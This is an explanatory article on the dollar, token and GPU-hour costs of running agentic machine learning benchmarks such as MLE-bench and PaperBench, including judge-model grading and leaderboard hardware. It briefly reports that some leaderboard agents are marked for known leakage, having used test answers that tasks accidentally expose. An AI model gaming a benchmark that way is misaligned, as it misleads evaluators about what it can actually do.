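# What it costs to run AI research benchmarks on agents: dollars, tokens and GPU-hours

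## What agentic AI research benchmarks are and what a run costs money for

An agentic AI research benchmark is a set of machine learning tasks that evaluators give to an AI agent, along with a computer, a time limit and usually a graphics processor (GPU), the chip on which most models train. An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command and reads the result before issuing the next, until it stops or runs out of time. The tasks resemble the daily work of machine learning engineers and researchers. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests the agent on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives a published paper and must rebuild its experiments without the original code. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan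 and Cohan, 2026), the agent receives a paper's code with the paper's proposed method removed, and must invent a method that beats the older ones that remain.

Most tests of language models are more like an exam. The evaluator sends a question, the model returns an answer, and a script compares it with a key. The evaluator pays for the text that goes in and comes out. HELM, a suite of 42 test scenarios that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 per commercial model, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That accounting is by the EvalEval Coalition, which maintains a shared format for evaluation results. But the cost depends on the number of questions, and most of them turn out to be unnecessary. Researchers cut HELM's computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models.

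Research benchmarks are harder to shrink because the agent trains models during the test. MLE-bench requires this, since the agent may not write predictions into its submission from its own knowledge and must produce them with a separate model that has to be trained. The GPU time an agent spends training and testing models is its experiment compute, which is separate from the computation that runs the agent's own language model. A provider usually runs that language model and charges the evaluator per token, which is a word or a piece of one, but an evaluator who hosts an open model on rented hardware pays for it by the GPU-hour. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor occupied for one hour, including any time it sits idle while the agent decides what to do next.

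### One run from start to finish

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. PaperBench is a good example because it involves nearly every kind of charge.

To begin the run, the evaluator starts a machine with a single Nvidia A10, a modest data-centre GPU with 24 GB of memory. Its disk holds the paper, some clarifications from the paper's authors and a file of instructions. Starace and colleagues let the agent work for up to 12 hours. At $1.50 per A10-hour, the full 12 hours cost $18.

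The scaffold is the software around the language model that gives it tools, manages how much text it sees and decides when it may stop. The PaperBench scaffold provides a command line, a way to execute Python, a web browser and a file reader. At each step, it sends the model the record of what has happened so far and gets back the next command. The provider charges for the input tokens the model reads and, at a higher price, for the output tokens it writes. Starace and colleagues estimate this API cost at $400 on average for a 12-hour run with o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024. That figure depends on the scaffold, because the version they priced prevents the agent from finishing early, while most models frequently stopped well before the limit with their plainer scaffold.

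The agent also receives a Hugging Face key for downloading models and datasets, and an OpenAI API key with $1,000 of credit, because some papers involve paid services such as OpenAI's fine-tuning. When an agent trains a model through such a service, part of its experiment compute is billed by that service, separately from the GPU rental.

When the agent is done, its code goes to a fresh machine with another A10, where a script the agent wrote has to reproduce the results from scratch. This guards against numbers that the agent just typed into a file. The rerun had a limit of 12 hours, but the scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which is about 14 cents of GPU time.

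Grading the agent's work also costs money. Human experts needed tens of hours per paper in early trials, so Starace and colleagues use a language model as the judge. It grades the work against a rubric, which has about 416 pass-or-fail criteria per paper on average. The judge assesses each criterion separately, and each time it receives the paper, the whole rubric and the ten most relevant files of the agent's code. Because it rereads so much material, grading one paper takes around 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, and costs about $66.

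| Charge | Quantity in one PaperBench run | Cost | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with one A10 | up to 12 hours | up to $18 | time limit × $1.50 |
| Agent's tokens | 12 hours of o1 | about $400 | authors' estimate |
| Outside services | OpenAI key with $1,000 loaded | up to $1,000 | credit available |
| Re-execution | 5.5 minutes on average | about $0.14 | average time × $1.50 |
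| Judge | 52 million tokens | about $66 | average token use × list price |

Excluding outside services, the run costs about $484, and the GPU accounts for less than 4% of that. This share doesn't generalise, because it reflects one cheap GPU and one expensive model. Grading can also cost almost nothing. MLE-bench scores a submitted file with ordinary code, and ResearchGym uses the original papers' evaluation scripts, so neither needs a judge to produce a score.

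### The cost formula

Evaluators rarely stop at one run. A pass is one run on every task of the benchmark, and a repeat is a further pass with the same agent, made to measure how much the results vary by chance. Chan and colleagues made at least three passes with each agent in their main experiments. In PaperBench's main experiment six models each made three passes over 20 papers, which is 360 runs, and Starace and colleagues report 646 runs in all. The general sum is:

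cost of an evaluation = agents × passes × tasks × (hours × GPUs × price per GPU-hour + tokens × token price + grading)

The bracket gives the cost of one run, and the terms in front of it give the number of runs. The hours include time spent on re-execution. If an agent uses outside services, their cost also goes inside the bracket.

Suppose an evaluator compares two agents on ten tasks, with three passes each, for a total of 60 runs. Each run takes ten hours on one H100 (a high-end Nvidia GPU) at $2.50 an hour, so the GPU costs $25. The agent uses 20 million tokens at an average of $5 per million, which adds $100, and the judge costs another $25. One run therefore costs $150, and the whole evaluation costs $9,000. If each run uses eight H100s, the GPU cost rises to $200, the run to $325 and the evaluation to $19,500. With one GPU and a model that costs 50 cents per million tokens, the run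 costs $60 and the evaluation $3,600. Whether GPUs or tokens cost more depends on the benchmark and the model being tested.

The single token price in the formula is an average. Actual prices differ so much between models, and between input and output tokens, that a token count alone is a poor guide to cost. In MLE-bench, o1-preview (an earlier version of o1) used 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens in an average pass. Hugging Face lists prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, against $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same token counts would cost about $3,040 at the Claude prices and $19 at the Gemini prices. These figures are not forecasts for either model, because agents differ in how many tokens they use.

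The formula leaves out the cost of building the benchmark. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write, and eight people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs attempted some of the papers for comparison. Someone who only wants to test a new agent does not have to pay for this work again.

"Run" can mean a single attempt at one task or a full pass over all tasks, and confusing the two can make a reader's figures wrong by a factor of 20 or 75. Hugging Face uses it for a full pass. Chan and colleagues use it for a pass when they give the GPU-hours and for a single attempt when they describe their repeats. Starace and colleagues call a single attempt a "rollout" and a pass an "eval run". Other authors count passes in "seeds", after the random numbers that make one attempt differ from the next.

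### What a GPU-hour costs

The EvalEval Coalition's accounting, published on 29 April 2026, converts GPU time to dollars at $2.50 per H100-hour and $1.50 per A10-hour. The dollar figures that follow use these rates, which need checking because GPU prices have changed.

The rental price of a GPU depends on the terms. Customers who rent on demand can stop at any hour but pay more than those who commit to a year. Spot machines are spare capacity sold at a steep discount, but the provider may reclaim them at short notice, which is a problem for a run that has to last 12 or 24 hours. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an attempt to summarize these prices in one number. The index is an hourly weighted mean of prices from large clouds, smaller GPU specialists and marketplaces, combined for the H100 with surveys of contract prices.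 SemiAnalysis lists the H100 at $2.82, alongside prices for other chips that date from April 2026 or earlier. The reference price is about 11% below that H100 price.

In April 2026, $2.50 was a fair if slightly low figure, and rents were already climbing. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Rents then kept rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, based on Ornn Data, that show H100 rents 35% above their January level. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*,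 which cites a customer notice that users had reposted.

Anyone renting H100s on demand in October 2026 may therefore pay 80% more than the reference price. For the one-GPU evaluation in the worked example, this adds $1,200 to a $9,000 bill, an increase of about 13%. With eight GPUs per run, it adds $9,600 to a $19,500 bill, an increase of about 49%.

The A10 price has a different weakness: it is unclear how much of the machine around the GPU it includes. Nebius has charged a single hourly rate for the GPU, processor and memory on its H100 servers since October 2025. Chan and colleagues gave each MLE-bench run 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one A10. They do not name a cloud provider, but Microsoft's *nva10v5 series* lists a machine with exactly those specifications, and Holori's *Azure standard nv36ads v5 Price* gives its rates as of April 2026: $3.20 an hour on demand, $1.41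 with a three-year reservation and $0.59 as a spot machine. The A10 price of $1.50 is therefore close to the reserved rate and less than half the on-demand rate. The 12 hours of the PaperBench run would cost $38 on such a machine at the on-demand rate. That is small next to $400 of tokens, but it would matter for a cheap model on a benchmark with long runs.

### Measured, maximum and expected cost

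A published cost can be a record of what happened, a ceiling or a guess, and authors do not always label which.

A measured cost comes from actual bills or usage logs, as do the token counts in MLE-bench and the 5.5 minutes of re-execution in PaperBench. A maximum cost assumes that every run uses all the time and hardware its protocol allows. Chan and colleagues calculated 1,800 GPU-hours for one pass of MLE-bench this way, by multiplying 75 competitions by 24 hours. An expected cost is the researchers' guess about runs they have not metered. Starace and colleagues put a pass of PaperBench's lighter, code-only version at $4,000 because they expect those runs to take half as long as full ones.

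Runs can take far less time than the limit allows. For re-execution in PaperBench, the 12-hour limit is about 130 times the average. For the agent's own working time, the gap depends on the scaffold. Two of the three scaffolds in MLE-bench tended to end their runs early, sometimes within the first few minutes, although the instructions told the agent to keep improving for the full 24 hours. The third, AIDE, keeps prompting the model until the time is up or it has produced 500 candidate solutions. The 1,800 hours are probably a decent approximation for AIDE and far too high for the other two, at least if the evaluator can give the machine back when the agent quits and doesn't have to pay for reserved hardware regardless.

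Benchmarks also differ in which costs they limit. Garikaparthi and colleagues limit both API spending and time, for instance to $10 and 12 hours on one task, so token and GPU costs are both capped in advance. MLE-bench's 24-hour limit caps GPU time but not token spending.

This largely explains why the published figures mix all three kinds. Hardware limits are known before the first experiment and take one multiplication to report. Token use appears only in the logs afterwards, and not everyone publishes it, so anyone compiling a comparison has to use whatever is available. Three of Hugging Face's figures, for example, appear in the same column but were calculated differently. Its figure of roughly $5,500 for a pass of MLE-bench combines a maximum for the GPUs with a measured token count. Its $140 to $840 for RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation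 METR, is the maximum GPU time multiplied by $2.50, with nothing for tokens. Its $4,200 for the code-only PaperBench is based on the authors' expectation.

Garikaparthi and colleagues include a similar column in their own comparison, which lists PaperBench at about $466 per task and ResearchGym at $10 to $20. The $466 matches the estimated $400 for an o1 run plus $66 for the judge, while the $10 to $20 is a spending limit. ResearchGym is surely cheaper, but the ratio between the two figures compares an estimated cost with a cap.

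## MLE-bench: 1,800 GPU-hours for one pass

MLE-bench tests agents on old Kaggle competitions. Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed competitions, screened 586 by hand and kept 75. For each one, the agent receives the description and dataset and must submit a file of predictions. A script scores the file and compares the result with the original competition's leaderboard of human entrants. If the score would have won a bronze, silver or gold medal on Kaggle, the agent gets that medal. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% when fewer than 250 teams took part, and in the top 10% when there were 1,000 or more. The main result is the medal rate, the share of runs that win a medal of any colour.

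The agent has up to 24 hours for each competition on a machine with one A10. The paper's appendix identifies the machine as the Azure type that rents for $3.20 an hour on demand. The resulting 1,800 GPU-hours per pass cost $2,700 at the reference price of $1.50 an hour.

With AIDE, o1-preview used 127.5 million input and 15.0 million output tokens in one pass, or about 1.7 million and 0.2 million per competition. These tokens cost about as much as the GPUs. Hugging Face puts the whole pass at roughly $5,500, which leaves about $2,800 for the API after GPU costs. It doesn't state the token prices it used, but $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens would give $2,812. One run on one competition then costs about $73, split evenly between the GPU and tokens.

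A real bill could differ from this estimate. At the on-demand price of the Azure machine, the GPU part rises to $5,760 and the pass to almost $8,600. The estimate also prices only o1-preview, although AIDE sends the results of each attempt to GPT-4o for feedback. Chan and colleagues also had a language model search the logs of medal-winning runs for cheating, and people then had to check its alarms by hand, all of which were false. Hugging Face extends its figure to nearly $100,000 for a comparison of six models with three passes each, which holds only if every model costs as much as o1-preview.

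The 1,800 hours are a maximum. AIDE comes closest to using them all, and lets a single training script run for up to nine hours. The other two scaffolds, MLAB and OpenHands, often end their runs early, sometimes within minutes. Chan and colleagues tried to prevent this in MLAB by rewording the description of the tool that ends a run, evidently with little success. Some runs also ended by accident, when the agent ran a command that overloaded the memory or disk and killed its own process.

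### More attempts, more time and more GPUs in 2024

Chan and colleagues ran AIDE for 16 passes with o1-preview and 36 with GPT-4o, and ran the four other agents in their main experiments for three passes each. These 64 passes used at most 115,200 A10-hours, which would cost $172,800 at the reference price, not counting tokens. They acknowledge that the cost may make it difficult for others to reproduce the experiments in full.

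The extra passes let them estimate how much it helps to try a competition several times. Suppose that c out of n runs on a competition won a medal. If someone draws k of those runs at random, the chance that at least one of them won a medal is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average of this over all 75 competitions is the medal rate for k attempts. For example, if 2 of 16 runs won a medal, a single attempt has a 12.5% chance of success and eight attempts have a 77% chance.

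For o1-preview, the medal rate doubled from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about what o1-preview achieved with one. Getting that rate from the cheaper model could cost more, because six passes take up to 10,800 A10-hours. The GPUs alone would cost as much as $16,200, about three times the full cost of one o1-preview pass. The multi-attempt rates also favor the agent, because they count the best attempt after grading. Someone with a real problem would have to pick the best of eight solutions without seeing the answers.

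Longer runs helped less than repeated attempts. When GPT-4o had 100 hours per competition instead of 24, and could produce 5,000 candidate solutions instead of 500, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. A pass of this length takes up to 7,500 GPU-hours, so the extra 3.1 points required up to 5,700 more GPU-hours, or $8,550. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly. It sometimes lost medals, because AIDE doesn't always choose its best solution. Six separate 24-hour attempts (144 hours in total) gave 17.0%, so starting over seems to have been a better use of GPU time than continuing, again if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

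The number of GPUs made almost no difference. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of runs with no GPU, 8.7% with one A10 and 10.2% with two. The standard errors are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 points, so the results are compatible with no effect. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

GPT-4o may well not have needed a GPU for the benchmark in 2024. In that case $2,700 of the $5,500 was waste, less the cost of renting the processors and memory without a GPU. But the experiment tested only one agent, which won few medals and rarely considered how long its code would take to run. The result is weak evidence about the agents of 2026, some of which can run eight training jobs on eight GPUs at once.

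### The Low-complexity split

Chan and colleagues sort the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The 22 Low-complexity competitions take less than two hours, the 38 Medium ones take two to ten, and the 15 High ones take more than ten. The paper recommends the Low split, which most later papers call MLE-bench Lite, to anyone who finds the full set too expensive.

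By the same calculation, the 22 Low competitions at 24 hours each take 528 GPU-hours, which cost $792. The token cost is less certain because the published count covers all 75 competitions together. If the Low competitions use an average number of tokens, o1-preview's tokens cost about $820, bringing one pass to around $1,600. Three passes, the minimum that Chan and colleagues recommend in the benchmark's code repository, would cost around $4,800, which is less than a single pass of the full set.

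Lite's datasets take up 158 GB, compared with 3.3 TB for the full benchmark. One skin cancer competition accounts for 116 GB of Lite's total. Downloading and preparing the full set takes about two days. Chan and colleagues add in the repository that people who run Lite can save more by shortening the runs or using weaker hardware, though this may lower the agent's score.

Lite scores are comparable only with other Lite scores and don't estimate the full score. Lite contains only Low competitions, and in the original paper o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of runs on those, against 8.8% on Medium and 10.0% on High ones.

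Lite also has a disproportionate share of faulty tasks. The repository lists 11 competitions with known problems, and 5 of them are among Lite's 22. In one, the agent must predict which requests for free pizza succeed, but a data field with the giver's username reveals the answer. In three others, the human scores are so close together that the top of the leaderboard barely differs from the middle. Chan and colleagues are holding back the repairs until a second version of the benchmark, since changes now would invalidate the results people have already submitted. Until then, everyone who submits a score has to include the faulty tasks and pay to run them.

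### Leading scores on the leaderboard

As of 15 April 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard is Disarray, an agent that combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and wins medals in 77.78% of runs. It is marked for known leakage, meaning its developers acknowledge using test answers that some tasks accidentally expose. LoongFlow, at 62.66%, has the same mark. The best entries without it are MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both at 61.33% on the full set and 80.30% on Lite. AIDE with o1-preview, the best agent of 2024, is at 17.12%.

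Leakage probably doesn't explain all of Disarray's lead. Four competitions in the repository's list expose information about the answers. If the list is complete and Disarray won its medals in all four because of leakage, its score without those medals would still be around 72%.

A later agent scores higher than the best unmarked entries. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 70.7% for one pass with 24 hours per competition and 76.0% for one pass with 48 hours.

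The leaderboard doesn't show what the scores cost, because it lists hours but not hardware or API spending. Readers can infer a little from the hours, since MLEvolve reached 61.33% in 12 hours while PiEvolve needed 24. But Chan and colleagues only recommend the A10 machine as a default, and developers may use other hardware if they disclose it. Readers have to look for the GPU-hours behind a score in the developers' own papers.

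### The hardware behind the scores

Many of these developers have replaced the A10 with a faster GPU, and some with several GPUs. Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMLGen*, gave each run 12 hours instead of 24 on one A800, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Their agent won medals in 36.4% of runs over three passes. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, tested an agent called ML-Master 2.0 on two RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards for 24 hours per run. They describe this as almost the same environment as MLE-bench requires, but the second GPU doubles the GPU-hours. ML-Master 2.0 won medals in 56.44% of runs, also over three passes.

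MARS+, a rival in *Pro² Agent*'s comparison, used two H100s for 24 hours and reached 62.7%. Pro² Agent used one A100, which is from the generation before the H100. *Praxist* (2026) describes the most generous setup, in which the agent can run up to eight one-GPU experiments at once for each competition on a shared pool of H100s.

Set-ups for Lite tend to be smaller. *MLExpert* (2026) allows one H200, 12 hours and at most 3,000 steps per task. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) tests its agent, HASTE, for 12 hours on one L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB of memory. *EurekAgent* (2026) keeps the 24 hours and the single GPU but covers only seven of the 22 competitions, partly to save money.

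| Agent | Competitions | GPUs per run | Time limit | Maximum GPU-hours per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, Chan and colleagues | 75 | one A10 | 24 h | 1,800 |
| AutoMLGen, Du and colleagues | 75 | one A800 | 12 h | 900 |
| ML-Master 2.0, Zhu and colleagues | 75 | two RTX 4090s | 24 h | 3,600 |
| MARS+, listed in *Pro² Agent* | 75 | two H100s | 24 h | 3,600 |
| Pro² Agent, short runs | 75 | one A100 | 24 h | 1,800 |
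| Pro² Agent, long runs | 75 | one A100 | 48 h | 3,600 |
| *Praxist* | 75 | up to eight H100s | 24 h, but 36 h on five tasks | 14,880 |
| *MLExpert* | 22 | one H200 | 12 h | 264 |
| HASTE, *Why Solve It Twice?* | 22 | one L40S | 12 h | 264 |
| *EurekAgent* | 7 | one GPU | 24 h | 168 |

The last column multiplies competitions, hours and GPUs, as Chan and colleagues did to get their 1,800 GPU-hours. It doesn't rank by cost, because an H100 costs more per hour than an A10 and does more work in that time. At $2.50 per H100-hour, one pass of MARS+ costs up to $9,000 in GPU time, more than three times the original $2,700.

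For Praxist, the same calculation gives a maximum of $37,200. *Praxist* reports about 1,157.5 hours of logged elapsed time over all 75 tasks, out of the 1,860 allowed, but warns that this is not a total of GPU-hours. If every task had kept eight GPUs busy throughout, the pass would have used 9,260 H100-hours, costing about $23,000. The actual cost would be lower if the agent sometimes ran fewer than eight experiments at once.

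In two cases, the GPU-hours counted for one pass leave out work that the agent's score depends on. Before the test, Zhu and colleagues let ML-Master 2.0 collect lessons from 407 other Kaggle competitions, more than five times the number in the benchmark. Without these lessons, its medal rate in a single pass on Lite fell from 72.7% to 54.5%. HASTE won medals in 17 of the 22 Lite competitions (77.3%), but only over several phases in which it stored skills for later use. In a single pass from a cold start, its medal rate was 40.9%. The 264 GPU-hours in the table cover only that single pass, and the higher score took some multiple of that.

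### What an extra hour buys

For GPT-4o in 2024, quadrupling the time added about three points. Newer agents seem to make better use of extra time. PiEvolve's two leaderboard entries scored 52.0% with 12 hours and 61.33% with 24, though both scores count unfinished runs as failures. Pro² Agent won 53 medals with 24 hours per competition and 57 with 48, which took another 1,800 A100-hours. It made only one pass at each limit, so some or all of the difference could be chance.

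As in 2024, many of the medals come early. In the records in *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper on another agent, the agent had a medal-winning solution for 35 of the 75 competitions within the first four hours, and for 54 by the end. These counts include every competition in which at least one of several passes won a medal, so a single pass would do somewhat worse. Still, a four-hour limit would cut a one-GPU pass from 1,800 GPU-hours to 300, and this agent would still win medals in about two thirds of the competitions in which it ever won one. The shorter limit would be enough to test whether an agent works at all, but it would hide the difference between an agent that stalls after four hours and one that keeps improving.

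### API costs in later work

Developers report API spending less often than hardware, and the figures they give can be hard to total. *ScienceFlow* lists a cost for each competition, but it counts spending on medal-winning runs only up to the first medal, and spending on other runs in full. The list is useful for comparing the cost of a first medal across tasks, but its total would understate the cost of a pass in which every run continues to the time limit.

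*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) shows more clearly where the money goes, by comparing 17 combinations of scaffold and model on 30 of the competitions. The scaffolds process similar numbers of tokens, and almost all of the API cost comes from cache reads. These are the reduced charges for resending text that the provider has already processed and stored. Malena, the simple scaffold that the paper proposes, works in one continuous session and keeps resending a growing record of it, so these charges accumulate.

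This makes a plain token count even less informative than it was in 2024. The 127.5 million input tokens o1-preview used could be cheap or expensive on a current model, depending on how many come from the cache. The paper also finds that hardware still accounts for most of the overall cost. In the o1-preview estimate, the cost was split evenly, while in the PaperBench run described earlier, tokens and grading made up nearly all of it.

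### Reused baselines and single passes

To show that a new agent is better, its developers need results for older ones. Zhu and colleagues compare ML-Master 2.0 with ten other agents using the benchmark's published scores, citing the "expensive cost" of a complete run. Three passes with each of the ten agents would have taken up to 54,000 GPU-hours on the standard machine, or $81,000 at the A10 price, before token costs. Du and colleagues use scores from the leaderboard or other papers, and *EurekAgent* reuses leaderboard results for its seven competitions.

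This is a reasonable way to save money, and the leaderboard exists partly for that purpose, but it means the agents in a comparison ran on different hardware and often for different lengths of time. Du and colleagues' table, for instance, has time limits of 12, 24 and 36 hours. The 2024 experiments suggest that hardware mattered little for GPT-4o. The same may be true of later agents, but nobody can check this from the published scores, because the model and the scaffold usually changed along with the hardware.

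Developers also save compute on the experiments meant to explain why their agent works, in which they remove one component at a time and measure how far the score falls. Zhu and colleagues and Du and colleagues both ran these experiments on Lite with a single pass per version. Du and colleagues' complete agent, AutoMLGen, won medals in 68% of competitions in that pass, but averaged 62.1% over three passes on the same competitions. That six-point gap is two-thirds of the nine points, or two medals across 22 competitions, that they attribute to the last component they added.

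With seven competitions, a single result counts for even more. *EurekAgent* reports a medal rate of 85.71% (six of seven), and the two versions of its rival Famou-Agent have 71.43% (five of seven) on the same tasks, so the lead is one medal in one pass. Gold medals are rarer, and their rates are noisier still. In *MLE-World* (2026), which uses 8-hour runs and three passes, one run on one task moves an agent's gold-medal rate by two points.

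*DataMaster* (2026) cuts GPU-hours to a quarter for any given time limit by running four Lite competitions at a time on one H20, another GPU that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Sharing a GPU is easier here because the agent may only select, clean and reformat the data. The model and training script stay fixed, so the 22 competitions no longer test whether the agent can choose and build a model.

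## PaperBench and its code-only version

PaperBench agents submit a whole codebase rather than the file of predictions that MLE-bench requires, and paying a judge to grade it is a real part of the cost. To make the benchmark affordable for more people, Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge grades only the code.

All 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Starace and colleagues excluded papers that require training on several machines at once or that depend on closed models such as GPT-4, which keeps the hardware requirements modest. They wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors. A rubric splits the claim that the agent has reproduced the paper into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes.

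The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final criteria. A Code Development criterion is met if the code correctly implements something in the paper, such as a training procedure. An Execution criterion is met if the agent's reproduction script ran a given experiment. A Result Match criterion is met if the outcome agrees with the paper, for instance if accuracy falls when a certain component is missing. The replication score is a weighted average of the judge's verdicts.

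### The cost of one pass and of three

With o1 as the agent's model and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, as the judge, one pass over the 20 papers costs about $9,700.

| Part of the pass | Calculation | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's tokens | 20 × $400 | $8,000 | authors' estimate |
| A10s during the runs | 20 × 12 hours × $1.50 | $360 | maximum |
| A10s during re-execution | 20 × 5.5 minutes at $1.50 an hour | $3 | average time |
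| Judge | 20 × $66 | $1,320 | average token use × list price |
| Total | | $9,683 | |

Hugging Face gives about $9,500 for the same pass. Neither figure includes the cost of outside services that an agent can pay for with its OpenAI key.

The runs can use more than 240 GPU-hours, because the 12-hour clock stops while the scaffold retries a failed call to the model's API, but the evaluator still pays for the machine. Most of these failures came from rate limits or server errors. Rate limits also prevented Starace and colleagues from finishing their experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their results don't include it.

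Re-execution is cheap because the agents' scripts did little. All of them finished within the 12-hour limit, though Starace and colleagues warn that future agents may need longer. If every script used the full 12 hours, re-execution would cost another $360. This cost should grow as agents get better, because a script that actually repeats a paper's experiments has more to compute.

Starace and colleagues recommend several passes because an agent's score on a single paper can vary widely. o3-mini scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4% in three attempts at one paper. Three passes with o1 cost about $29,000, and eight would cost more than $75,000. The average over all 20 papers varies much less, with a standard error of 0.7 points for o1 after three passes. Repeated passes are therefore most useful for finding out which papers an agent can replicate.

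Hugging Face puts the cost of a comparison the size of the main experiment, with six models and three passes each, at more than $150,000, but that figure is based on every model costing as much as o1 did in the $400 estimate. The $400 estimate is for IterativeAgent, the scaffold that keeps the model working until its time is up. The main experiment used the simpler BasicAgent, and all the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early with it. Some of the six models also cost far less than o1.

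The judge's prices, however, don't depend on which model it grades. At $66 each, grading the 360 runs of the main experiment would cost about $23,800. The true figure may be lower, since a submission without a reproduction script automatically fails all Execution and Result Match criteria. Still, the judge could easily cost more than the agent when a cheap model stops after an hour.

### Why grading takes 52 million tokens

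The judge rereads the paper for every criterion. If the submission is too long to read at once, it reads the paper twice per criterion, first to rank the submitted files by relevance and then to grade. To grade, it writes down what a correct solution would look like, compares this with the files and gives a verdict. Another model, GPT-4o, converts the verdict into a 0 or a 1.

The average rubric has 416 criteria, so judging each one takes, on average, about 120,000 input tokens and 4,800 output tokens and costs about 16 cents.

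The cost of grading must differ a lot between papers. The shortest rubric has 69 criteria and the longest has 1,963, so at 16 cents per criterion they would cost about $11 and $310 to grade. These estimates are rough because papers and submissions also differ in length. The longest rubric belongs to a paper on neural networks that solve differential equations, and 1,815 of its criteria are about whether an experiment ran. That rubric has almost a quarter of all the criteria in PaperBench but counts for a twentieth of the average score, since each paper has equal weight.

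Starace and colleagues make a small mistake in explaining the $66. They say they calculated it from o1's prices, but they also report that o1 would cost about $830 per paper as a judge, so the $66 must come from o3-mini's lower prices.

### Choosing a judge

To find out which models grade well, Starace and colleagues built a separate test called JudgeEval. They took partial replications of five papers, graded them by hand and compared each model's verdicts with their own. They summarize the agreement with the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the human graders agree with. Recall is the share of the human graders' passes that the judge also passes. The formula is

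F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose humans pass 40 of 100 criteria and a judge passes 50, including 36 of those 40. Its precision is 36/50 = 0.72, its recall is 36/40 = 0.90, and its F1 is 0.80. A judge can't get a high F1 by passing everything, because its precision would drop, or by passing only the safest cases, because its recall would drop. The published scores are averages over the five papers.

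| Judge | Cost per paper | Cost per pass of 20 papers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | $0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | $160 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | $1,320 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | $1,440 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | $2,400 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | $16,600 | 0.84 |
| Human expert | $1,200 | $24,000 | the standard for the others |

The cost of human grading is hypothetical and assumes 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. Grading took tens of hours per paper in early trials, so the real cost could be several times higher.

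o3-mini is clearly the best choice here. GPT-4o costs almost twice as much and agrees with humans less often. o1 is better by 0.01, which could easily be chance with five submissions, and grading a pass with it would cost twice as much as the o1 agent's own tokens. GPT-4o-mini would save $1,160 per pass, but it is only 0.10 better than random guessing.

o3-mini's F1 is 0.94 on Result Match criteria and 0.82 on Execution, but only 0.72 on Code Development, a gap the overall F1 doesn't show. Comparing a number with a table in the paper is easier than telling from code whether an algorithm is correct. Code-Dev keeps only the Code Development criteria, so its scores depend entirely on the judgments o3-mini makes least reliably.

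Starace and colleagues also tried to make grading cheaper without dropping any requirements. Their experimental judge cuts the rubric's tree at a set depth, merges everything below each cut into one larger requirement, and scores that requirement between 0 and 1 instead of passing or failing each part. Cutting at the third level reduced the cost about tenfold, which would bring grading to around $7 for one paper and $132 for a pass over the benchmark. On the submission they show, the score stayed close to the full rubric's score.

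But that result comes from a single submission, and PaperBench mentions other cases where the method worked badly. The judge has to weigh many requirements at once, which is harder than checking them one by one. A tenfold saving may well be realistic with a stronger judge, but anyone who wants to use the method should first test it on JudgeEval.

### Thirty-six hours instead of twelve

Starace and colleagues also ran o1 with IterativeAgent for 36 hours, saving its work every hour and grading the versions from hours 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36. On the four papers that human participants also attempted, o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The humans started more slowly but overtook o1 after about 24 hours of work.

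Extending the time limit to 36 hours raised o1's score on the whole benchmark from 24.4% to 26.0%. If o1 kept using tokens at the same rate, a 36-hour run would cost $1,200 in API charges and a pass over the benchmark would cost $24,000. That would be $16,000 more for a gain of 1.6 points. Grading several versions of the same run adds to the cost because the judge has to grade each one separately. At $66 per version, grading five would cost $330 per run.

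The scores for each kind of criterion show where o1 got stuck.

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | o1, 12 hours | o1, 36 hours | Best human attempts on three papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 3,674 | 43.3% | 42.4% | 72.4% |
| Execution | 4,076 | 4.5% | 7.4% | 20.4% |
| Result Match | 566 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 8.9% |

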